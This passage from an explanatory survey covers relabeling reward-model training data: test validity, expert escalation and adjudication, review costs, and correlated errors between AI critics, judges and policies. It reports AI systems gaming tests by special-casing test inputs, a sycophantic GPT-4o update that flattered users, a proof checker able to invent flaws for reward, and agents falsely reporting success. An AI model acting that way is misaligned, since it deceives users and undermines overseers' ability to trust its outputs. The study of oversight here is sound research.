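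One easy check is to run the tests on the unrepaired code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) did this for performance improvements that AI agents had written and projects had accepted. In 17 of 28 cases, the accompanying tests also passed on the old code, so passing them was no evidence that the change had made the code faster.

Developers can also have a model write new tests from the task description, but *TestJack* (2026) warns that such a test may encode a wrong expectation. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found that most of the tests a model wrote to block faulty programs also rejected the correct solution. Both projects therefore discard any new test that the reference solution fails. A relabeling round often has no reference solution, because users seldom supply one with their requests. Someone then has to check the test against the request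 before anyone relies on the result.

### When passing stops meaning much

Test results also lose value as the policy learns to pass the tests. Let *p* be the share of answers that are flawed, *d* the share of flawed answers that fail the tests and *e* the share of sound answers that fail them. The probability that a passing answer is flawed is

*p*·(1 − *d*) / [*p*·(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *e*)],

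and the probability that a failing answer is flawed is

*p*·*d* / [*p*·*d* + (1 − *p*)·*e*].

Suppose *p* = 0.2, *d* = 0.6 and *e* = 0.05. A passing answer then has about a 10% chance of being flawed, and a failing one has a 75% chance. Now suppose that after more training 20% of answers are still flawed, but the tests catch only a tenth of them. A passing answer now has a 19% chance of being flawed, almost the same as the 20% chance before testing. A failing answer has only a 33% chance, because most failures now come from faulty tests. A labeler who still trusts the results as much as before will be too confident that passing answers are correct and that failing answers are flawed.

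In the study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, the programs that misled evaluators came from a policy trained on simple tests of the kind evaluators write. Rajan found similar cases in data used to train coding agents, including programs that detected the test inputs and handled them as special cases. Inputs the policy has not trained on expose these tricks, so developers should write new tests as well as collect new labels at each refresh.

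A labeler may also stop reading once the tests pass. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured how much a careful reader can still find. It showed four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers knew this, but not whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. Even measured against that baseline, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

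Some of these rejections were for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which a reward model for correctness should not treat as errors. But maintainers also rejected changes that broke other code or failed to fix the problem. The rejection rate for current agents may well be lower, because the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none of the models could revise its work after feedback, as a human contributor would.

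METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid change for only one task. OpenAI's 59.4% isn't directly comparable because OpenAI had selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have faulty tests. How far a labeler should trust a failed test therefore depends on how the developers chose the answers to relabel.

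Some flaws get past both the tests and the reviewer. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 changes by AI agents after projects had accepted them. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human-written changes in the same projects. When they were accepted, the changes that would need fixing looked nearly the same as the rest. Where developers can track code after it is in use, later fixes could supply corrections that no relabeling at the time of acceptance would have produced.

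Labelers may benefit from seeing what the tests covered, as well as whether they passed, when nobody will follow up on an answer. A labeler who sees that "/etc/passwd" was the only forbidden path tested has a reason to try another.

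## When does it help to send an answer to an expert?

When a labeler can't tell whether an answer is right, even with a critique and test results, developers can send it to another reviewer. This is expensive, but the reviewer may know something the labeler doesn't, spend more time on the answer, or make a decision that everyone else will accept.

### Knowledge, time and authority

The best-known measure of how much specialist knowledge used to help comes from GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry by Rein and colleagues. Experts wrote the questions so that a web search would not reveal the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results. People who held or were working towards a PhD in the right field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Highly skilled people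 from other fields answered 34% correctly, though they had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing would have given 25%, so extra time helped little on these questions without specialist knowledge.

A popular subset, GPQA Diamond, would exaggerate this gap, because it keeps only the 198 questions that both experts got right and most non-experts got wrong. AI models have also overtaken the experts. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark came out, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. If a scientist and a current model disagree about an exam question like these, the model is more likely to be right. That doesn't carry over to the policy's remaining errors, because those are by definition cases a model got wrong.

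Medicine has gone through a similar change. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors to build HealthBench, which scores answers in realistic health conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them. By April 2025, unedited answers from o3 and GPT-4.1 scored higher than doctors' answers. OpenAI points out that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers. Finding mistakes is also a different task from writing answers, so a doctor may still notice a dangerous dose in an answer more complete than the one they would have written.

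For some answers, the reviewer mainly needs time. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,128 recordings of AI agents carrying out tasks on computers and phones. Three graduate students independently went through every screenshot and action in each recording, decided whether the agent had succeeded and wrote down why. They disagreed on 282 recordings, a quarter of the total, which two senior reviewers then examined together. The reviewers discarded 109 recordings with quality problems rather than label them. The whole process took about 800 hours, or 43 minutes per recording.

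When annotators disagree about what a label should mean, it helps to send the answer to someone with the authority to decide. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, two annotators judged each prompt independently, then discussed any differences based on the guidelines rather than their own preferences. Serious disputes went to the data teams and finally to the algorithm developers. A developer may know less about the subject than the annotators, but can decide what the reward should favor.

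### Adjudication compared with a majority vote

Adjudication means settling a disagreement by discussion or a further judge. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared adjudication with voting for grading photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Three retina specialists graded each photograph alone, then discussed every photograph they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs without discussion. The table shows the share of moderate or worse cases each group caught before any discussion, taking the specialists' final consensus as correct.

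| Graders | Individually | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Retina specialists | 74–82% | 88.1% |
| General ophthalmologists | 75–76% | 83.8% |

The specialists' vote missed 25 of 210 cases that the same three people later agreed on after discussion. In each of the 25, their first grades had differed, and discussion gave a grader who had noticed something the chance to point it out. On this evidence, letting specialists discuss cases helped more than replacing ophthalmologists with specialists, which raised the majority's catch rate by only 4 points. That comparison slightly favors the specialists, because their own consensus was the standard.

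Discussion also exposed systematic errors. Dust and lens marks, which recur across many images from the same camera, often resemble the tiny bulges in blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease. Other disagreements came from differing definitions. When judging whether the central retina might be swollen, some specialists counted fatty deposits up to two disc diameters from the center, while the protocol for the test images allowed one. The specialists settled on one disc diameter and reassessed the affected images. But the researchers' tuning set kept the two-diameter rule, so the same photograph could have had different correct labels in the two sets. Developers who settle a dispute about the rules need to apply the decision to old labels too.

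The specialists discussed only photographs on which they initially disagreed, so if all three missed the same damage, the photograph went into the reference set as healthy. If their errors were independent, their individual miss rates would produce only two or three such cases among about 210. There could be many more if the specialists tended to miss the same kinds of damage, and the study could not detect these cases.

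Agreement after a discussion is also weaker evidence than agreement before it. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), annotators who ranked long AI-written research reports agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussing them. Some presumably noticed real errors, and some may have given way to a confident colleague. Developers should keep the independent first judgments so they can check which happened.

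Krause and colleagues also show how a small number of adjudicated labels can help a model. They used 3,737 adjudicated images, about 0.22% of the number they trained on, only to choose settings such as image resolution and the type of neural network. The training labels themselves came from cheaper grading. Measured against adjudicated labels, the new model's AUC for moderate or worse disease was 0.986, compared with 0.942 for an earlier model. (AUC is the probability that the model gives a diseased image a higher score than a healthy one.) The new model also had far more training images, a higher resolution and a newer network, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the adjudicated set.

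The evidence is stronger for using such a set to evaluate models. When the researchers raised the image resolution, the model's AUC for mild or worse disease seemed to improve by less than one point against majority-vote labels, but it rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against adjudicated labels. With only the noisier labels, they could easily have decided that the higher resolution wasn't worthwhile. A team with a small expert budget might therefore spend it first on a set for choosing between reward models.

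### When the experts disagree

For the HealthBench project, doctors judged whether an answer met a written criterion, usually with two doctors per case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the doctors disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Much of their agreement could be due to chance, because they said "met" 77% of the time, and two people giving that verdict at random equally often would agree on about 65% of cases.

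Replacing a few unreliable doctors wouldn't have helped. Differences in how strict doctors were overall explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 points. Missing information mattered more. The graders disagreed 28.0% of the time when a separate group of doctors had judged that the conversation left out context or was ambiguously worded. When the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed 13.4% of the time, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. If an answer depends on whether the user is pregnant and the conversation never mentions it, sending the answer to a more senior doctor won't help. It is better to leave the answer out of the data or write a rule for such cases. Missing context still explains only a small part of the disagreement, since these categories accounted for about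 3% of its variation.

Differences of taste are another problem, because they can enter the data as corrections. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons between AI answers, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the comparisons. On the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other, the two groups still picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

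MultiPref has no answer key, so some of those reversals may reflect errors that only the experts saw. But if a developer always let one expert overrule the crowd, the label would often depend on which expert reviewed the answer. One safeguard is to ask the expert to name a flaw that another person can check. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) told its expert annotators to focus on major errors and omissions, partly to improve agreement. If the expert prefers the other answer but can't name a flaw in this one, the developer can record the preference and leave the correctness label unchanged.

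### Which answers to escalate

An escalation rule determines which errors an expert gets the chance to see.

| Trigger | Errors it can bring to an expert | Errors it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| The labeler is unsure | Those in answers the labeler finds difficult | Those the labeler confidently misses |
| Labelers disagree | Those that at least one labeler notices | Those that all of them miss |
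| A critique stays unresolved | Those the critic raises and the labeler can't check | Those the critic never raises |
| The stakes are high | Any in the chosen subjects, suspected or not | Those in every other subject |
| Random audit | A fair sample of all errors | Most of them, because the sample is small |

The first three triggers depend on a person or model suspecting a problem. A rule based on stakes, such as sending every answer about drug doses to a pharmacist, can also catch errors that nobody suspected, but only in the subjects that the developers thought to list.

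Sending answers to an expert only when labelers disagree misses more errors when ordinary labelers can't do the task. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabeled 120 German TikTok items for hate speech without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of all items and 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous, so the rule would have worked well there. It would have failed badly in the medical study by Cecil and Freedman, where the first annotators often agreed on sections that turned out to contain errors.

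OSReward treated unanimous verdicts as final unless the recording became a candidate for a special set of hard cases. When senior reviewers rechecked the 373 candidates, they corrected 18 labels (about 5%) that were simply wrong, even though many of the candidates had already had senior review. The other 646 recordings in the final benchmark did not go through this recheck, so their error rate is unknown.

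AI judges can help catch more errors, but they share some of the labelers' weaknesses. The 27 judges that Sun and colleagues tested tended to fail on the same recordings, mostly by accepting an agent's false report of success. A majority vote of the top three judges scored only about one point higher than the best single judge. On 99% of the recordings, at least one judge was right, so sending an answer to an expert whenever any judge disagrees would miss very few errors, but it would also send experts many answers with nothing wrong.

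Developers who rely on a single AI judge can also miss many of the comparisons where experts would disagree with the crowd. In Jha's data, when the expert and crowd majorities differed, the three judges agreed with the crowd 40% to 46% of the time. If developers sent comparisons to experts only when the judge and the crowd disagreed, experts would never see those cases.

Predicting which answers experts will disagree about, and sending only those to a full panel, would save money. Borgohain and Mariathas tried this on HealthBench with features such as the answer's length and the criterion's wording. Their best AUC was 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. They cite earlier work on retinal photographs that reached 0.78, so the approach seems more promising for standardised images than for open-ended answers.

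### What expert review costs

Multimodal RewardBench paid its experts $250 an hour. The professional annotators on Cheems completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. Suppose, then, that an expert at that hourly rate takes 15 minutes per answer, which comes to $62.50. If a share *π* of the answers sent for review is flawed and the expert catches a share *k* of the flaws, each correction costs

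$62.50 / (*π*·*k*).

The table applies this to the invented batch of 1,000 approved answers, 200 of which are flawed. The critic flags 120 of the flawed answers and 120 sound ones. We assume the expert catches 90% of flaws and wrongly rejects 2% of sound answers.

| What the expert reviews | Cost | Errors corrected | Wrong labels afterward | Cost per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 answers | $62,500 | 180 | 36 | $347 |
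| 240 chosen at random | $15,000 | 43 | 161 | $347 |
| The 240 flagged answers | $15,000 | 108 | 94 | $139 |
| The flagged answers and 76 random others | $19,750 | 115 | 89 | $171 |

Reviewing flagged answers is by far the cheapest way to get corrections, and its advantage grows as flaws become rarer. If only 5% of the approved answers were flawed, each correction would cost about $1,390 with a random sample and $400 with the critic's flags. The 76 random extras in the last row cost roughly $660 for each additional correction, but their main purpose is to estimate the critic's recall, as described earlier.

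The third row also makes the expert's contribution look larger than it is. In the original version of this example, ordinary labelers reviewed the same 240 flags and left 128 wrong labels, while the expert left 94. If ordinary labelers cost $30 an hour and worked at the same speed, the expert would cost $13,200 more and leave 34 fewer wrong labels, which is about $390 for each error avoided. It would make more sense to have ordinary labelers read the flags first and send the expert only the ones they can't resolve.

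Several research groups have looked for better ways to divide a labeling budget. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes the method from *Hybrid Preferences*, the paper by Miranda and colleagues that introduced MultiPref. The method predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on various mixtures of human and AI labels, then uses the best predicted mixture to decide which comparisons go to people and which go to a model. Miranda and colleagues tested the resulting reward models directly and by using them to pick the best of several answers, but left open whether the benefit carries over to training a policy.

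*RLTHF* (2025) comes closer to relabeling. A language model labels everything, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. They use its scores to find labels that are probably wrong, have people correct those, and repeat. The paper reports matching the quality of fully human labels with less than half the human effort. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) used much smaller budgets, from 32 to 512 human labels alongside several hundred AI judgments. Its method for choosing comparisons beat a rival method at all 15 budget combinations, but the lead narrowed as the number of AI judgments grew.

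All three treat the human label as the target. That is reasonable when people are the better judges, but it doesn't settle which people's labels to use. Jha points out that the MultiPref paper assumes annotators within each group don't vary, which is hard to maintain when its two experts disagree half the time. A routing method trained on such labels may learn to send experts the comparisons where their tastes differ most from the crowd's, whether or not anyone has made a mistake.

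### The wrong expert, or one who has already read the critique

Seniority is a poor substitute for the right specialty. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease. Senior physicians from other specialties scored significantly differently from both groups of blood specialists. After all the physicians saw diagnoses suggested by language models, their scores rose overall and the differences between the groups were no longer significant. This suggests that a good assistant can make up for part of a missing specialty, but with seven physicians in each group and five cases, it doesn't show that the groups had become equally good.

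Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that doctors on HealthBench agreed with each other more when judging within their own specialty. However, the researchers had to guess each doctor's specialty from the cases that doctor had judged, and they consider the test too weak to rule out an effect. Two doctors working outside their field can also easily share a misconception, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

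Matching answers to specialists is simple when the subject is obvious. Multimodal RewardBench recruited experts for each of 30 subjects, and Cheems assigned prompts to annotators based on their expertise and past performance. When the subject is less obvious, a program can learn whom to ask. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) simulated three experts who each knew only some categories of image, and trained a method to send images to more suitable experts. But the method learned from the correct answers, which developers in a relabeling round have only for their control items.

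How an answer reaches an expert can also influence their judgment. If a critique is attached, the expert reads an argument that the answer is wrong before forming an opinion. They may also assume that nobody would have escalated the answer without good reason. We lack direct evidence on how much this sways experts during relabeling. The studies of verdicts and one-sided arguments described earlier give cause for concern, although most of their participants were not specialists.

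Experts may also ignore good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked on difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One proposed explanation is that the physicians held on to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but the trial did not test this.

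Developers can avoid much of the problem by using the AI's opinion to choose what people see, while keeping that opinion hidden from them. *CropReward* (2026) did this when collecting preferences on 106,995 pairs of cropped photographs. The votes of five AI judges determined how many people looked at each pair, but those people never saw the votes. An expert queue could work the same way, with some unflagged answers mixed in so that the expert can infer little from an answer being there. The expert would give a verdict before reading the critique. This takes some extra time, and it may be impractical for a long program in which the expert needs the critique to know where to look.

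### When experts are overruled

Expert review helps only if the people in charge act on what the expert finds. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. Some experienced staff who tried it before release reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. However, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, though none of those required for release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. OpenAI chose to rely on these results over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision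 it later described as "the wrong call".

The live comparison was a weaker check than it looked. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this reward weakened the main one that had been limiting sycophancy. Both the new reward and the comparison relied on what users liked, so both were prone to miss answers that were too agreeable. The expert testers were the only reviewers in this account with a different point of view.

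Their warning was also hard to act on. The hands-on testing did not explicitly check for sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. A more specific complaint, such as that the model praised a plainly bad plan, would have given OpenAI something to test on a few hundred prompts before the release. In a relabeling round, an expert who senses a problem but can't yet name it should be able to hold an answer back while someone looks for examples.

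OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases on qualitative evidence even when the metrics look good. It is hard to judge from one case how much weight such evidence deserves, especially since the case became public because the testers turned out to be right. OpenAI does not report how many earlier updates "felt off" to someone and caused no trouble. Developers could learn how much weight to give their own reviewers by recording each objection they overrule, along with the reason, and checking later who was right.

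## Which errors stay hidden from the critic and the labeler alike?

A critique can correct a wrong label only if the critic detects the flaw, puts it into words and makes a claim that the labeler can check.

A policy might write a calendar function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, which is wrong for 2100. A critic that applies the same rule will miss the error at the first step, detection. At the second step, a critic may correctly rate a long proof as unsound but blame the wrong line. The labeler checks that line, finds it sound and leaves the proof approved. At the third step, a critic may correctly warn that two parts of a program can occasionally overwrite each other's data. A labeler who has never dealt with timing bugs runs the program five times, sees nothing wrong and dismisses the warning.

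If the critic detects a share *d* of the flaws and correctly explains a share *e* of those, its recall *r* in the earlier formula is *d*·*e*. Labelers then accept a share *a* of the correct explanations, so the share of flaws that leads to a corrected label is

*d*·*e*·*a*.

If each step works 80% of the time, only 51% of the flaws get corrected. These rates are averages, and for a particular kind of flaw, any step's success rate can be close to zero.

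### Mistakes that models share

If the critic and the policy are related models from one developer, they were probably trained on much of the same text and in similar ways, so the critic may make the same mistakes as the policy. But models from different developers also share more mistakes than one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company overlapped more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some wrong options are more tempting than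 others, which would produce some overlap between any two models. Whatever the cause, a critic that would have given the same wrong answer as the policy is likely to approve that answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models as

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

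where the expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. The researchers then asked nine models to judge written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for how accurate those models really were. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model was the more accurate of the two, at 51% to 41%.

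Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They excluded pairs from the same developer, so copying within a company can't explain the trend. They tested only multiple-choice questions, and the cause is still unclear.

Errors are also harder to catch when the critic belongs to the same model family as the model that wrote the answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 21 models check solutions to problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Models that were better at solving the problems more often accepted wrong answers written by themselves or by other models in their family. They were slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. The paper defines the benefit of checking as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers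 that are correct. This benefit was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other families.

Shared misconceptions may be only part of the reason. Qwen3 models wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, so they had probably caught many of their own mistakes before the formal check began.

*Verification Mirage* isolates the effect of self-checking more directly. In this 2026 study, six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images. The analysis accounted for how lenient each judge was and how easily each model's errors got past judges in general. Every model was still more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors.

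Even so, a critic built on the same model as the policy can catch some of the policy's errors. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several reasons. The critic can focus on one claim, look up a source the policy never opened, or investigate a conflict between two of the policy's attempts. It can also follow a checklist that people wrote after earlier failures. If the policy makes the same mistake in every attempt, the attempts don't conflict, so the critic needs outside evidence or a checklist item that happens to cover the mistake.

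### What a critic from another family adds

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by GPT-5.4 raised the share to 56.7%.

Two GPT-5.4 reviews did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from using a second model family. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third developer, did no better than Claude. The errors were also planted, so they may not reflect Claude's own misconceptions, where an outside critic should help most.

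*Hard2Verify* (2025) found that, on hard mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own answers than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's answers, so some of those errors were probably hard for any model to detect. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest checker of the three, could not identify the errors in the stronger models' answers, so a critic from another family still has to be good enough to follow the policy's work.

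Combining strong models from several companies gives less protection than the number of companies suggests. Hossain and colleagues measured the average error correlation of 0.21 on small open-weight judges, but they also tested leading commercial models on 400 pairs of answers. The fourth column below gives the equivalent number of independent judges for each panel, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)·ρ), where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is their average error correlation.

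| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| These three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| These six and five small open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models in the first row come from three different companies, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the benchmark's labels, since accurate judges will all be marked wrong when the label is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation, but they tested this on the small judges, whose many errors would hide the effect.

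Adding the five small models doubled the independent information, because their errors overlapped little with those of the larger models. The majority vote of the three best models was still more accurate on this benchmark, although the mixed panel did best on a second one. For relabeling, it may be better to use a weaker model that makes different errors to select answers for review than to count its vote.

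### Flaws that a critic detects but can't explain

Saunders and colleagues asked whether a model that can tell an answer is poor can also point out the flaw to a person. To compare these abilities on one scale, they measured how well each helps in choosing between answers:

- *Generator (G):* the average quality of one answer from the model.
- *Discriminator (D):* the quality when the model writes two answers and keeps the one it rates as less likely to contain a flaw.
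- *Critique (C):* the quality when the model writes two answers and a critique of each, a person judges whether the critiques are valid and how severe the flaws are, and the answer with the milder criticism wins.

The gap between detecting and explaining errors is D − C, where D is how well the model's own ratings choose between two answers and C is how well its critiques do. One way to measure each is how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary one, counting a tie as half a win. If the ordinary answer is the first of the two, a perfect chooser keeps it half the time, which is a tie, and picks a better answer the other half, so its win rate is 75%. Choosing at random gives 50%. If the model's ratings reached 65% and its critiques 60%, the gap would be 5 points.

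The researchers trained each model on answering, rating and critiquing together, so it could use what it learned from rating answers when writing critiques. Choosing among answers by either ratings or critiques generally beat taking a single answer. On summaries, ratings beat critiques by about the same margin across model sizes. Among four artificial tasks, ratings did better on logic puzzles, while critiques did better on addition and reading questions. In most of the four, the gap may have moved in critiques' favor as models grew. Overall, there was no clear sign that models' ability to explain errors catches up with their ability to detect them as they get larger.

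A positive gap doesn't prove that the model has found a flaw it can't describe. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise a labeler's writing style and learn that this labeler's answers tend to draw criticism. Its low rating would then be a useful warning, but not one based on a specific flaw. A negative gap is also easy to misread, because a person screens only the critiques for validity, not the ratings. For summaries, people also judged the final quality, so flaws they couldn't see didn't count.

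In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 university-level mathematics proofs written by language models and had experts mark the errors. They counted how often each model rejected an invalid proof, then how often its reasons also matched the experts'.

| Model | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reasons | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 73.3% | 55.1% | 21.1% |
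| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 3.6% |

If labelers accepted 80% of GPT-5.5's correct explanations, they would fix about 44% of the labels on invalid proofs, even though the model rejected 73% of those proofs.

The first two columns differ by 18 points for GPT-5.5, but some of this gap may be luck. The model also rejects 21% of valid proofs. If it rejected invalid proofs at the same rate when it had missed the real error, that would account for about 9 of the 18 points. The rest could be errors that it noticed but described badly. Claude Opus 4.8's main weakness was failing to reject invalid proofs. It let 62% of them through, though it nearly always gave the right reason when it did reject one.

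Training can produce a critic that detects flawed work but misidentifies the flaws. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first rewarded a proof checker for giving the same score as human experts. They realised that the checker could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score while inventing the flaws. They then trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real and supported the score, and made its rating part of the checker's reward. The average quality of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. The second model also produced these quality ratings, so the checker may partly have learned to write analyses that this model rates highly. Still, the result suggests that developers can improve a checker's explanations separately from its ability to detect flawed proofs.

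During relabeling, developers can record the critic's score as well as its critique. If the score is low but the labeler rejects every flaw the critique lists, the answer is a reasonable candidate for expert review.

### Claims that the judge doesn't check

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied the third step with a weaker language model in the labeler's place. It judged whether a stronger model's answer to a programming problem or logic puzzle was correct. In the baseline, the stronger model defended its answer unopposed. In the other condition, the stronger model also played a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer.

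The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't score well by approving every answer. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Critic and judge | Task | Change in score with critic (points) | Judge did its own check, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
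| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The last two changes are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a simpler prompt cut the third gain to 7.3 points. Where critics helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often and rejected about as many correct ones. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing.

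Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only when it is better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer, and when the judge verifies the critic's claims. In the two pairings with no gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Because both conditions failed together, the study can't show what happens when only one fails. It also covered only five pairings, which is a small sample.

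In the three successful pairings, the judge's final score was within 3 points of the critic's, so the judge mostly matched the critic without improving on it. The critic's remaining mistakes were mainly wrong answers it had approved, and these are the errors that stay hidden from both the critic and the judge.

The researchers propose an audit before anyone relies on critiques. Developers would test whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone, and whether the judge still verifies claims when a critic is present. In a relabeling round, developers could run this audit on their controls, comparing the critic with unaided labelers on each kind of flaw, since a critic that is better on average can be worse on one kind. They could also record whether labelers open the cited source or run the suggested input before accepting a critique.

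People may behave differently from these judges. The developers in the study by Tufano and colleagues checked each item against the code, while DeepMind's raters often followed wrong verdicts. A team would have to audit its own labelers to find out how they behave.

### Can critiques be critiqued?

If a labeler can't check a critique, another critic could examine it. This might work because checking a specific objection is often easier than finding the flaw. Wen, Lou and colleagues tested the idea on people helping people, people helped by AI, and AI alone.

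In the first experiment, 32 people worked on five sets of 64 exam questions. One group answered the questions, a second compared two of those answers, and a third also saw two of these comparisons, or critiques, before giving a final answer. In mathematics, accuracy was 66% for the first group, 83% for the second and 91% for the third. Each final answer in the third group drew on the work of five people, so the researchers also calculated how accurate majority votes would be with about the same total effort.

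| Exam | Vote on answers | Vote on critiques | One critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Critiquing the critiques scored 2 to 9 points higher than a vote on plain answers, but only 0 to 4 points higher than a vote on critiques, a difference of fewer than three questions per exam.

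The results with AI assistance were no more convincing. In the three combinations of exam and model described earlier, people did slightly worse when they saw critiques of critiques as well as critiques. In the fourth, the English exam with the larger model, accuracy was 67.2% with solutions alone, 64.1% with critiques added and 71.9% with critiques of critiques added too. The averages over all four combinations were 62.1%, 64.5% and 64.1%, respectively.

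The selection of questions matters even more for hidden errors. The researchers removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. This made sense for their purpose, since there is little to compare when all the answers are alike, but it excluded the questions that the model most consistently got wrong.

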